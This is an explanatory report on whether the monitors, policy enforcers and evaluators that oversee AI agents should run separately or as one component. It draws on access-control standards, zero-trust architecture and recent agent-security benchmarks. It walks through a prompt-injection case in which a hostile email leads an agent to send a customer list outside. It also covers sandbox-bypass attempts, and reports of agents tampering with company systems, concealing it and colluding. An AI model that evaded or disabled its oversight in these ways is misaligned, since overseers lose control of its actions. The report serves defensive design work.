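# Separating or combining the monitors, policy enforcers and evaluators that oversee AI systems

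## What are monitors, policy enforcers and evaluators, and how can they be arranged?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages, changing files or moving money, often in long sequences with no person approving each step. The companies that build and use agents add components to oversee them. A monitor observes what an agent does and flags what looks wrong. A policy enforcer checks each proposed action against rules and blocks those that the rules forbid. An evaluator measures how well the agent and its safeguards perform. Engineers disagree about whether these should run as separate services or whether one small component, on which everything else relies, should perform most of these functions.

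Agents now have far more ways to act than they did two years ago. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. Over the same months, the share of tools that change something rather than only read it rose from 27% to 65%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*.

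### One email and three overseers

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to answer customers' letters. The agent opens a message in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. It then opens the company's customer list and prepares an email to an outside address with the list attached.

At this point no email has been sent. The model has only produced a structured request, in effect "call the email tool with this recipient, this text and this attachment", which ordinary software has to carry out. Surapani and colleagues consider this the natural moment for a check, because the questions of who is asking, on whose authority and with what data all have definite answers. They also want the check at every call, because an agent that received a broad permission at the start of the day could otherwise use it for something nobody had in mind.

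The policy enforcer receives the proposed call, along with any context its designers supply, and can block the call before the tool runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets out the steps for a similar case. The enforcer intercepts the call and sends a policy engine a description of the action type, the tool's arguments and the message context. The engine evaluates rules in Datalog, a small logic language, against facts about the action, the event that prompted it, the authenticated identity of the person behind it and the history of the run. If the engine returns "deny", the enforcer never releases the email, and the agent receives an explanation.

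Some designs can hold a doubtful action instead of immediately allowing or refusing it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a checking proxy that holds a doubtful call and shows a human reviewer the concrete request beside the clause of the agent's mandate that triggered the review. In *Kairos* (2026), the enforcer holds a doubtful effect in a staging area and can release it later. The argument for holding is that the enforcer can only approximate where data came from and what the user intended, so a strict yes-or-no check must err towards either refusing honest work or letting attacks through.

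A monitor sees more than an enforcer but has less power. It reads the whole session, during the run or afterwards, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Suppose the outside address belongs to a real business partner and the rules allow mail to partners. The enforcer then follows its rules and lets the email through. The monitor can still notice the order of events: a stranger's message, then a customer list that no customer had asked about, then an attachment. It may also read the model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Bowen Baker of OpenAI and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, recommends investing in that kind of monitoring but warns that, like every known oversight method, it misses some misbehaviour.

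Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions on what an agent can do depend on somebody having predicted the failure, while monitoring is meant to catch failures that nobody predicted. However, a monitor may raise the alarm late. They mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

The evaluator looks at many cases together, before or after deployment, and does not decide whether this email is sent. It has an effect only when people act on its results, for example by delaying a launch, rewriting a rule or replacing a monitor. Suppose the company's evaluator takes 1,000 past email calls, and human reviewers agree that 50 of them should be blocked. The enforcer had blocked 45 of those 50, along with 19 of the 950 legitimate ones, so it caught 90% of the bad calls and its rate of false denials (blocked legitimate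 actions) was 2%. But 19 of its 64 blocks, almost a third, were of legitimate calls, because legitimate calls are much more common. The evaluator needed the reviewers' labels because the enforcer's own log doesn't distinguish harmful emails that were let through from other permitted emails.

Evaluators are often outside bodies. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests what new models can do and how well the safeguards around them work. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies to find weaknesses.

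The literature does not use these names consistently. The "monitor" in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) suspends each tool call, computes the resulting state and blocks the call if that state breaks a rule, so it is a policy enforcer in the sense used here. Other designs include both a monitor and a policy enforcer. FORGE, which *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes in a survey of recent work, pairs an enforcing component with an observability service, and a formal contract specifies what each may assume about the other. A component's name is a less reliable guide to its role than what it can see, when it acts and whether it can stop anything.

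### Deciding and enforcing

A policy enforcer has two parts. The decision point determines whether an action is allowed. The enforcement point sits in the path of the action and carries out the decision.

The split between deciding and enforcing is much older than AI agents. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard language for writing access policies, takes the terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" from joint work by an internet body and a systems-management body. It matches them to the "access decision function" and "access enforcement function" of an earlier ISO standard. In XACML, the enforcement point receives a request and passes it on. The decision point gathers any further facts it needs, such as the requester's role or the time of day, evaluates the policy and returns one of four results: permit, deny, not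 applicable (no rule covers the case) or indeterminate (an error occurred during evaluation).

OASIS gives a practical reason for the division. Enforcement points can be part of web servers, remote-access gateways or email programs, and the same policy may have to hold at all of them. If each had its own rule format, somebody would have to write the same rule several times. With a common request format, people can write the policy once and analyse it without knowing where it will apply. In the insurance company, the rule "customer lists stay inside" could then cover the email tool, the file-sharing tool and the web browser.

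The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built on the same pair for "zero trust", an approach to network security in which no user or machine gains trust from its location on the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which executes it by issuing credentials and instructing enforcement points to open or close a connection. These components communicate over a control channel separate from the one that carries application data.

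Once the two parts are separated, the enforcement point needs to be told what to do when it gets no clear answer. A system fails closed if it blocks the action when a checking component is broken or unavailable, and fails open if it lets the action through. XACML defines two similar kinds of enforcement point. A "deny-biased" one allows access only on a clear permit, and a "permit-biased" one refuses only on a clear deny. The standard doesn't define what its basic enforcement point does when the result is neither a permit nor a deny, so a builder who hasn't considered this may discover the system's behaviour only during an outage. At the insurance company, failing closed would stop all letters from going out while the policy engine restarts, whereas failing open would give the attacker a reason to crash the engine.

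### What "separate" can mean

People who recommend separate overseers may mean quite different things by "separate". Two components can be separate in at least six ways, and in each case they can still share something else.

| Separate in | What it means | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Code module | Different parts of one running program | Memory, credentials, crashes |
| Process | Two programs, each with its own protected memory | The machine and its administrator account |
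| Machine | Two computers or virtual machines | Passwords, keys and the people who run both |
| Credentials and administrator | Different keys, and different people with the right to change each component | Software, suppliers, the underlying AI model |
| Underlying model and training | Two AI models with different training | Servers, owner, sources of training data |
| Organisation | Different employers and budgets | The AI model, the cloud provider, the test cases |

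Separation in one row does not imply separation in the others. For example, a company could run its monitor in a different country from the agent it watches, under a different administrator's keys, but build both on the same language model. The monitor and the agent would then tend to overlook the same things. Similarly, an outside security firm could write the enforcer but deliver it as a library that loads into the agent's own process.

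Rose and colleagues note that the boxes in their diagram are logical components. One machine may do the work of several boxes, and one box may consist of several pieces of hardware and software. Some commercial products merge the policy engine and the policy administrator in a single service. In a common arrangement, the enforcement point is split into a small program on the user's laptop and a gateway in front of the resource. A diagram with three separate boxes therefore shows very little about which components would fail together.

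ARM, the agent system described in *Causality Laundering* (2026), separates some components and combines others. Its enforcement layer runs in a different process from the language model, so the agent cannot edit the rules. Inside that layer, four policy checks run in sequence, and a refusal from any one of them blocks the action. The checks are separate in code, but an attacker who took over the process would control all four.

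### Where an overseer can sit

Five placements are common. The closest to the agent is a library inside the agent's own process, with a few lines of code around each tool call. It is fast, has access to the agent's full context, and shares memory with the program it checks. A sidecar is a helper program that runs beside the agent in its own container (a packaged, partly isolated environment) and handles the agent's traffic, usually with one sidecar per agent.

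A gateway is a shared service that many agents' requests must pass through. *Mandato* is a gateway that agents connect to as if it were the tool server, so they don't need to be modified. The real tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity.

With a sandbox, the operating system usually limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach, whatever the agent declares it is doing. *Kairos* places its enforcer at a similarly low level, on the host machine's input and output, because a check at the tool call covers only the actions an agent announces as tool calls. The last placement is a hardware-isolated enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields even from the machine's own operating system. An outside party can verify remotely which code is running in the enclave.

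Another possible location is the model itself, which is attractive because the developer only has to write the rules into the agent's instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an audit of defences for agents, applies a test that is more than fifty years old and rejects this as enforcement, because a policy written as prompt text comes with no guarantee.

### The older ideas behind the argument

In 1972 a panel under James P. Anderson, working for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program or user to reach a resource. Despite its name, it is a policy enforcer. It must always be invoked, the programs it governs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it is correct.

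*Ring-0 by Default* concludes that only defences outside the model can meet the first two requirements. Its examples include hooks that intercept tool calls, a layer that controls which tools the agent may use, and sandboxing on the host. It considers the third demanding but achievable, because researchers have proved the correctness of a real operating-system kernel, seL4. That result is encouraging for a short list of rules, but nobody can verify a monitor that is itself a large language model in this way. The paper adds that Anderson's criteria test a mechanism, and a system with a sound mechanism can still be unsafe. *Causality Laundering* claims all three properties for ARM, but the first holds only if every route to the tools runs through ARM. If the insurance company's agent also has a command line with internet access, it can send the customer list without calling the email tool,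 even if the enforcer on that tool works correctly.

The trusted computing base is a wider notion, covering all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system to be secure. For the email, it includes the enforcement point, the policy engine, the password store and the operating system under them. "Trusted" here means relied upon, so a trusted component may still be full of bugs. Engineers try to keep the base small because careful review and mathematical proof take a lot of work, and every extra part could contain a mistake that breaks the system's security.

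Whether a monitor belongs to the trusted computing base depends on how its output is used. If it only sends alerts to a person, a bug in it can lose an alert, but the enforcer's rules still hold. If the company later saves reviewers' time by letting the enforcer approve any email that the monitor scores as harmless, the monitor becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though its code hasn't changed.

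Separation of duties, a rule from accounting and the control of people, says that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. For example, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also sign it off. XACML provides for this, and OASIS gives the example of a large financial transaction that needs approval from more than one person, each acting in a different capacity. An agent that drafts an email and then judges whether it is safe breaks the rule. Two agents that split these tasks but run on the same model arguably break it too.

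The tension between the camps is already visible in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles that security engineers still teach. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping a design as small and simple as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. Another is separation of privilege, which means using a lock that needs two keys, so that different programs, people or organisations can hold them and no single accident or betrayal opens the lock. A third is fail-safe defaults, the forerunner of failing closed.

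Economy of mechanism favours one component with little code, while separation of privilege favours at least two, which adds code and connections between them. Both principles are sound, but a designer with a fixed budget has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

A design satisfies the second principle only if each of two components can refuse an action on its own and the action needs the consent of both. Putting the decision point and the enforcement point on different machines does not achieve this. An attacker who controls the decision point can have it return "permit", and one who controls the enforcement point can ignore a "deny", so compromising either one is enough, and there are now two targets. Even when both components must consent, the benefit depends on how often they fail on the same cases. If two checks each wrongly pass one harmful email in a hundred, and their errors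 are unrelated, both will pass about one in ten thousand. If they err on exactly the same emails, both will still pass one in a hundred, and the company is paying for a second check that catches nothing the first one misses.

Current designs fall into three broad groups. Supporters of separate services want the monitor, enforcer and evaluator to run separately, with different keys and preferably different models and owners, so that a single breach or blind spot cannot defeat all three. Supporters of a single trusted component want observation and enforcement in one small, heavily tested mechanism that observes all activity and leaves no gaps between parts. Mixed designs keep the policy at a single decision point and place enforcement points wherever an agent's actions take effect.

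## Does separation keep an AI agent from interfering with its overseers?

Supporters of separate services point out that a running program can change anything in its own memory, overwrite any file its user account can write to, and use any password it holds. If an agent can reach its overseer in these ways, it can damage the overseer even without malice. An agent told to free up disk space may delete the folder that contains the audit log. A coding agent that keeps getting a "permission denied" error may treat the permission check as the bug and remove it.

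An attacker who has taken over an agent through the text it reads would deliberately look for the check, and could write to anything the agent can write to. A check stored in files or memory that the agent can change works while the agent behaves well, but may fail in the cases the company installed it for. However good its rules are, the check has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

This section is about separating the agent from its overseers by using different processes, files, credentials or machines. The tampering argument applies less directly to whether the monitor, the enforcer and the evaluator also need to be separated from one another.

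OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents in its internal tests had tampered with company systems and in some cases tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). A documented case of an agent switching off its own monitor would be stronger evidence for separation than tampering in general. OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, and much more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning.

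### What each boundary stops

Instructions are the weakest boundary. A company can write "never send customer lists outside" into the agent's prompt, but the agent reads that instruction in the same stream as user messages, retrieved documents, tool results and possibly an attacker's text. Microsoft makes this point in its announcement of the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing policy checks in agents. In an internal Microsoft test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones, 26.67% of the attacks succeeded against an agent protected only by safety instructions. The exact figure deserves little weight because Microsoft wrote the test and was promoting an alternative, but a rate anywhere near one in four would make instructions a poor safeguard on their own.

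The Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, from April 2026, lists agent identities, reliability monitoring and a kill switch among the toolkit's other parts. The toolkit therefore combines several overseers in one product, which a developer can run with more or less separation from the agent.

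The least separated form of oversight is a library inside the agent's own program. A walkthrough by Microsoft (2026) adds a policy check, a list of permitted tools and an audit record to an existing agent "in the same process". If the library refuses a call, the surrounding program doesn't carry it out, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. This protection weakens if the agent can run its own code inside that program, because Python code can ordinarily alter other Python code in the same process, including the check.

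Microsoft's *Architecture*, the toolkit's design document, puts the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code, and explains that terms such as "kernel" are an analogy with operating systems. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, without isolation by the operating system or the hardware. For high-security use, the design document recommends running each agent in a separate container, with the toolkit inside it. This limits what a rogue agent can do to the rest of the machine, but it doesn't isolate the toolkit from the agent.

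Some weaknesses don't depend on how separate an agent is from its overseers. The toolkit allows every action by default if nobody loads any rules. Microsoft describes a developer who forgets to load them and sees a "governed" status on the dashboard while every action goes through. The toolkit also gives each agent a trust score, which rises with successful tasks and compliance with policy. The top tier, at 900 points out of 1,000, brings full system access and the power to modify policies, according to mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog. Companies can change these tiers, and probably should change this one, because a hostile email could still manipulate an agent with a long record of good behaviour.

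A sidecar, a separate container that runs beside the agent's, gives the toolkit its own protected memory, so hostile code in the agent's program can no longer overwrite the policy engine. Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes this setup for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs code, browses the web and manages files. The two containers share a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs them, and the sidecar's rule files are read-only.

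However, the guide warns that OpenClaw does not call the sidecar automatically. The software that runs the agent has to send each proposed action to the sidecar and follow its decision. The guide lists automatic interception as a planned feature. For now, the sidecar can decide whether to allow an action but cannot enforce that decision, so an agent that can reach its tools another way can bypass it.

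A separate process may also depend on the agent's side for information. Under the Agent Control Specification, the policy engine evaluates a "snapshot" that the host program passes in. The snapshot includes the session's earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data and the state of any approvals. If an attacker controls the host program, the engine will apply sound rules to a false account of what happened.

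A sandbox can stop an agent from getting around a policy check, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to everything the process does. Microsoft's *Integrating with NVIDIA OpenShell* describes combining the toolkit with OpenShell, a sandbox from the chip maker NVIDIA. The toolkit determines whether an agent should make a given call, OpenShell restricts access to files, network addresses and programs, and either can block the action. In the example configuration, the agent can connect only to the sidecar and one model provider, so it gains very little by skipping the check. Microsoft has announced comparable containment options for agents in Windows.

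Isolating an agent's process is less effective if the agent holds credentials for systems outside it. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during the next, unrelated task. Anyone who takes over the agent during the second task also gains access to the mailbox. The toolkit neither tracks nor revokes such tokens.

One remedy is to give the agent no credentials, so that it cannot use a tool even if it bypasses the check. InfoQ describes a gateway that validates, decides on and executes requests in separate components, while the agent has no credentials and cannot call the infrastructure directly. *Mandato* relies on the same idea, and its tool servers accept connections only from its gateway.

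Separate credentials can also limit what an agent commits a company to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes an agent that is authorized to process an approved invoice, comes across a subscription renewal, and may infer that paying for it is part of the job. OpenAI recommends authorizing the agent only to process the invoice and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

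The last step, a separate machine, guards against flaws in the isolation between containers. Containers on one computer normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that exploits a kernel bug could escape its container and reach the sidecar. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, makes this harder, and Microsoft offers a guide to using one to protect against container escapes by OpenClaw. The toolkit's design document also suggests sending audit records to external write-once storage. An agent that fully controlled its machine could then stop sending new records but could not erase the old ones. A second machine adds little without separate credentials, though, because an agent could use a stolen administrator password over the network.

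### How much each layer stopped in one benchmark

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports measurements of some of these boundaries. Its design has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" means that a person must approve. An executor, which holds the privileges, runs only what the gate has approved, after rechecking the approval. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports unresolved items, but does not decide on individual actions. The gate is the decision point, the executor is the enforcement point and the auditor is a kind of monitor. The layer consists of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, and the gate makes its decisions without a language model.

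Jing assumes that the adversary is the agent itself, or someone who has taken it over, and fully controls what the agent proposes. The adversary cannot modify the gate, the rules or the log, because the agent cannot write to them.

The benchmark contains 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the check, 31 attacks on the approval mechanism and 32 deliberate breakages, such as a missing rule file. Five of the 122 bypass attempts could not have run on the test machine anyway, so the main results use the other 117. Jing evaluated eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no check to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox. The counts below follow from Jing's percentages and paired comparisons.

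| Variant | Bypass attempts let through, of 117 | Effective attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that matches text in commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full architecture plus operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

For comparison, Jing instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then ran each model five times on 150 of the cases. With only that instruction, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the bypass cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. All five runs agreed on only 48.7% to 71.3% of the cases, depending on the model.

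These percentages look somewhat worse than they are because Jing counts a request for approval as permission, assuming that only the agent is there to answer it. Astra requested approval in 32.7% of all its calls, including those for legitimate tasks, and an attentive person would presumably have refused some of those requests. Jing counts the gate's "ask" answers the same way, so the comparison is consistent in this respect, but the models were tested on fewer cases than the gate.

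In the table, the simple gate stopped 64 attempts that had succeeded without it. The rest of the architecture, which added structured requests, logging and blocking on errors, stopped 15 more, and the sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36. So one fixed check outside the model and one boundary enforced by the operating system account for 91 of the 106 attempts stopped. The other parts are still useful. The executor's second check, for example, guards against changes made after approval, which these cases don't measure. But much of the gain came from an enforced boundary, and rather little from the number of roles. Jing says this too, and warns that crediting the architecture with the sandbox's results would overstate what the design achieves.

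The improvement was smaller on openly dangerous operations. In the 74 such cases, Jing's false-allow rates were 31.1% with the simple gate, 29.7% with the full architecture and 23.0% with the sandbox. Some of these false allows may be cases that the gate would have referred to a person.

The 7.7% also needs to be treated with caution because it comes from a model of the sandbox. Jing first predicted each outcome from a description of how the sandbox behaves, and later actually ran 94 of the bypass attempts. Of the 66 that gave a usable test of the sandbox, five took effect, a rate of 7.6%. This is close to 7.7% mostly by luck. The model had predicted a rate of 3.0% for the same 66 attempts, and none of the five successes it predicted across all 94 was among the five that occurred.

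In a second experiment, Jing ran the same attempts with the sandbox on and with it off, and obtained 88 usable pairs. In 45 of them, the attempt was blocked with the sandbox on but ran with it off, and the reverse never happened. This is the paper's best evidence that an enforced boundary stops attempts that the rules alone do not, because the experiment ran real commands and changed only the sandbox setting.

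The same tests also illustrated the tampering argument on a small scale. Jing ran them on a copy of the system because running them in place would have destroyed the gate under test, but during the first round without the sandbox, two attempts reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the change, and Jing restored the file and repeated the round with new exclusions. With the sandbox on, one of the 66 attempts still deleted a decoy file that should have been out of reach, without any sign of refusal.

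In this system, then, the sandbox also keeps the agent away from the gate. The 30.8% figure for the full architecture without a sandbox depends on the agent being unable to damage the gate, which is doubtful without the sandbox. An agent that could delete the rules might do much better than 30.8%.

Jing, the sole author of this preprint, tested a self-built system on a self-built benchmark, using one Windows computer. Jing adds mechanisms step by step, but only two of the steps change a single mechanism, and the preprint never compares the same checks combined in one component with those checks split across several. The results support putting an enforced boundary between an agent and its checks, though the system wrongly refused some legitimate work. They cannot show whether four roles do better than one program that performs every check from behind the same boundary.

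### When agents can approve one another

Separation of duties works among people partly because a clerk cannot approve her own payment. Kovrr, a cyber-risk company that Jing quotes, objects that agents can in effect approve their own actions "by routing through each other". If one agent prepares payments and a second approves them, the first can still send the second a message arguing that a payment is urgent and legitimate. In effect, one party then makes the decision, even though the company divided the work between two agents.

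Companies build systems of this kind. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that describes financial firms where one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. Agents have also cooperated against their operator's wishes. Insurance Journal reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments collaborated with other agents.

The objection is largely right when the approver is itself an agent, and separate processes or machines do not answer it. The payment agent has a legitimate channel for sending requests to the approving agent. Hostile text that has taken over the payment agent can reach the approving agent through that channel, without the payment agent having to break into the approving agent's memory.

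Jing's gate is less exposed because it is not an agent. It applies fixed rules, so the same action under the same rules produces the same decision, whichever model proposed it and however persuasive its justification. Fixed rules still have gaps, as the 36 successful attempts show. When the rules return "ask", someone has to decide, and that decision is again exposed to interference.

Jing calculated the headline figures as if every "ask" were granted, which is the worst case. The 7.7% is therefore the rate for a lone agent that approves all its own requests. It doesn't cover several agents that divide an attack between them, because Jing excluded collusion from the study.

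Requiring more approvals doesn't help much if agents can supply them. The toolkit's sample policy, in the post by mosiddi, requires two approvals within 30 minutes before an agent may delete records or write to certain production systems. If both can come from agents that read the same poisoned document, the second adds little protection. The toolkit also lets an agent pass on only a narrower set of permissions than it holds. This prevents delegation from creating new powers, but an agent that already has the power to approve can still misuse it.

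An approval credential that no agent holds does answer the objection. Jing's system treats silence as refusal. In one unattended test, the sandbox denied an operation and the agent asked for wider access on its own initiative, but the request failed because nobody was there to grant it. Had a person been present, the agent could have tried to persuade them, a risk that Jing names but does not measure. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* similarly lists unsafe decisions by human approvers under time pressure among the remaining risks.

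The tampering argument so far does not require separating the overseers from each other. A single program could monitor, decide and enforce, provided it ran under its own credentials and outside the agent's reach. The case for separating the overseers arises when one of them reads text that an attacker can write. A monitor built on a language model has to read the agent's messages and documents, so an attacker can direct text at the monitor as well as the agent. If the monitor has the enforcer's keys, or can run code in the enforcer's process, a successful attack on the monitor may also defeat the enforcer.

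If the monitor and the policy enforcer are separate, the monitor can at worst give a wrong report. In the Agent Control Specification, for example, classifiers and language-model judges contribute findings, and a policy engine applies the written rules and returns the verdict. If an attacker fools a judge, the engine can return a wrong verdict wherever a rule relies on that judge's findings. But the judge cannot change a rule that forbids sending email to outside addresses, as long as it has no access to where the company stores that rule.

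## Is one small trusted component easier to secure than several?

One enforced boundary can keep an agent away from all of its overseers, so a designer could put the monitor, the policy enforcer and the log behind it and run them as one program. Here, combining overseers means having them share a process or a protected machine, along with its keys and administrator. Supporters of this design argue that each extra component adds code, keys and connections that can fail, and that engineers can check one small mechanism much more thoroughly than several larger ones.

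### Fewer parts to get wrong

Suppose the insurance company runs its monitor, its enforcer and its log as three services. Each needs a key to prove its identity to the others, an update process, and someone authorized to change it. Each needs code to read the others' messages, some of which contain text written by an attacker, such as the body of the hostile email. Three services can have three connections and six can have fifteen, so the number of connections to check grows faster than the number of services. In a single program, most of these connections become function calls, which don't expose a network port or require a key that an attacker could steal.

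Putting two overseers in the same program doesn't make the connection between them safe. The designer also has to simplify that connection or remove it. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between applications and AI models, includes a logger and lets customers add guardrails, which are checks on requests and responses. LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug in March that involved both. If a custom guardrail returned the full request as its result, the gateway could log the request's headers too, including API keys in plain text. The keys could then turn up in traces that anyone with access to the monitoring system could read.

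A single component gives engineers one place to apply a fix. Researchers found that a forged header could, under certain conditions, let someone reach LiteLLM's management pages without logging in. LiteLLM updated its whole cloud service before it announced the flaw. A company that had made the same mistake in five separate services would have to find and fix each one.

A careful reviewer could probably read Jing's whole oversight layer in a few days, but the layer also relies on the Python interpreter and the operating system. Running three services on three machines means configuring and patching three copies of both.

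### When a second component adds safety

Whether extra components help depends on how many of them an attacker has to defeat. If a check at the email tool, a gateway and a sandbox can each stop the customer list from leaving by email, the attacker has to defeat all three. But if the list could leave by email, through a file-sharing tool or through a web browser, and a separate enforcer controls each route, the attacker has to defeat only one.

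Suppose each component has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that these events are independent, so a break-in at one component doesn't change the chance of a break-in at another.

| Arrangement | What the attacker must defeat | Chance that the list can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks that can each block the same email | All three | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008% |
| One component that guards everything | That component | 2% |
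| Three enforcers that each guard a different exit | Any one of them | 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 5.9% |

Three redundant checks are 2,500 times safer than one component, but three enforcers that each guard a different exit are about three times less safe. Recommendations to add layers and to use fewer parts can therefore both be right, depending on whether the components back each other up or guard separate exits.

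The results depend heavily on the independence assumption. If one stolen administrator password opens all three components, the chance is 2% in every row. Redundant checks then have no advantage, and splitting the exits among three enforcers does no harm. Redundant checks also lose much of their advantage if they tend to miss the same attacks.

The 2% for the single component is also generous, because a program that does three jobs probably has more code than a program that does one. The single component beats the three separate enforcers only if its chance of compromise stays below 5.9%. A company that bundled the three existing programs together might end up near that figure, and each break-in would open every exit. The argument for a single component therefore works only if it is simpler than the three programs put together.

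Even at 2%, the combined component has fewer but worse break-ins. With three enforcers, the company can expect attackers to open 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 exits a year. With one component, a break-in is about a third as likely (2% against 5.9% a year) but opens all three exits, so the expected number is again 0.06. If one open exit is enough to lose the customer list, the company should prefer the combined component, because break-ins are rarer. It may decide differently if the same break-in also lets the attacker delete the log of what left.

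Monitors, enforcers and evaluators don't fit neatly into either case. An enforcer and a monitor that can halt a run are redundant only for harms that both can recognise in time. A decision point and an enforcement point are not redundant, because an attacker can bypass the policy by compromising either one.

### Omega, a combined design with internal walls

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, December 2025) describes Omega, a research system that puts agents and most of their oversight into one confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it, and a graphics processor with similar protection runs the language model. Omega is for companies that run agents on a cloud provider's computers but don't want to rely on that provider's honesty.

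Inside the virtual machine, the processor enforces three privilege levels. The "trusted monitor" has the highest. It sets the memory permissions of everything below it and records a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each piece of system software as it loads. Despite its name, it doesn't watch the agents. The orchestrator runs one level down. It starts the agents, checks their actions against policy and logs what they do, so it is the policy enforcer and also keeps the record that a monitor would read. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, each in its own sandbox without direct access to the network.

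If the insurance company's agent ran in Omega, it could call the email tool only through the orchestrator. The orchestrator would read the destination, function and arguments from the request, and a policy engine would check them against rules. These rules can restrict recipients, limit how often an agent calls a tool, or require the user's permission. The orchestrator would then forward the request or return an error, and log the decision. The agent could not bypass this check because it would have no network connection of its own.

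Bodea and colleagues tested the policy engine against five types of attack, which succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without the engine and in none with it. They wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, and used mock-up tools. The results show that the engine applies its rules correctly, but a real company also has to think of the right rules. The defence against one of the five types depends on the user refusing a request for confirmation. The policies also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. With the strongest of three models, 99% of prompts led to the correct tool call without an attack, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policies on.

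The measured costs were moderate:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per agent turn, compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer on average |
| Time per agent turn, compared with containers | 36% longer on average |
| Time per agent turn, compared with one confidential virtual machine per agent | 5% to 20% shorter |
| Memory, compared with one confidential virtual machine per agent | 10.55 times less |
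| One policy check | 39.8 milliseconds, under 2.5% of a request to the model |

These figures come from a prototype that lacked the privilege levels and the verified boot process, so nobody has yet tried to break through these protections in a working system. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a small separate test that the privilege levels would take up at most 0.03% of total running time. That estimate is plausible because an agent calls the orchestrator only a few times per turn.

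### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a remote user check which software a machine is running. The processor signs a report that includes a hash of the software it loaded first, and that software hashes what loads next. The user compares the hashes with the expected values. Omega attests the platform (8.3 seconds), the model (15.6 seconds) and the agent (1.6 seconds) separately and can reuse the results. For each request, it then measures only the new input, policy and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

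Bodea and colleagues verified this protocol with an automated prover. They proved that if a user accepts the report, a genuine Omega instance in the stated configuration computed that result for that request, and an attacker on the network learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the processor's own attestation works and that the connection to the software registry is secure. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through such things as timing.

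Combining makes attestation simpler. A user of Omega checks one platform, whereas a user of three separate services would have to check all three and also confirm that they are connected as promised. But a hash only identifies the software, so an orchestrator with a bug that lets some emails skip the policy check would still pass attestation. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as expected once it has passed attestation, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise.

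Omega therefore deploys the components together but keeps some separation of privilege between them. An attacker who took over the orchestrator still could not alter the monitor's measurements. However, the services that store the logs and operate the graphics processor have the same privilege level as the orchestrator, so the hardware does not isolate them from it. This layer is also large, since it consists of Linux, which has millions of lines of code, and an orchestrator written in Python. Only the monitor above it is meant to be small enough for people to verify.

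### What a single deterministic monitor makes provable

When a policy enforcer is very simple, people can prove things about it that no test could establish. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that runs under a "runtime monitor", which this report calls a policy enforcer. A trusted planner writes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outside. The enforcer then allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

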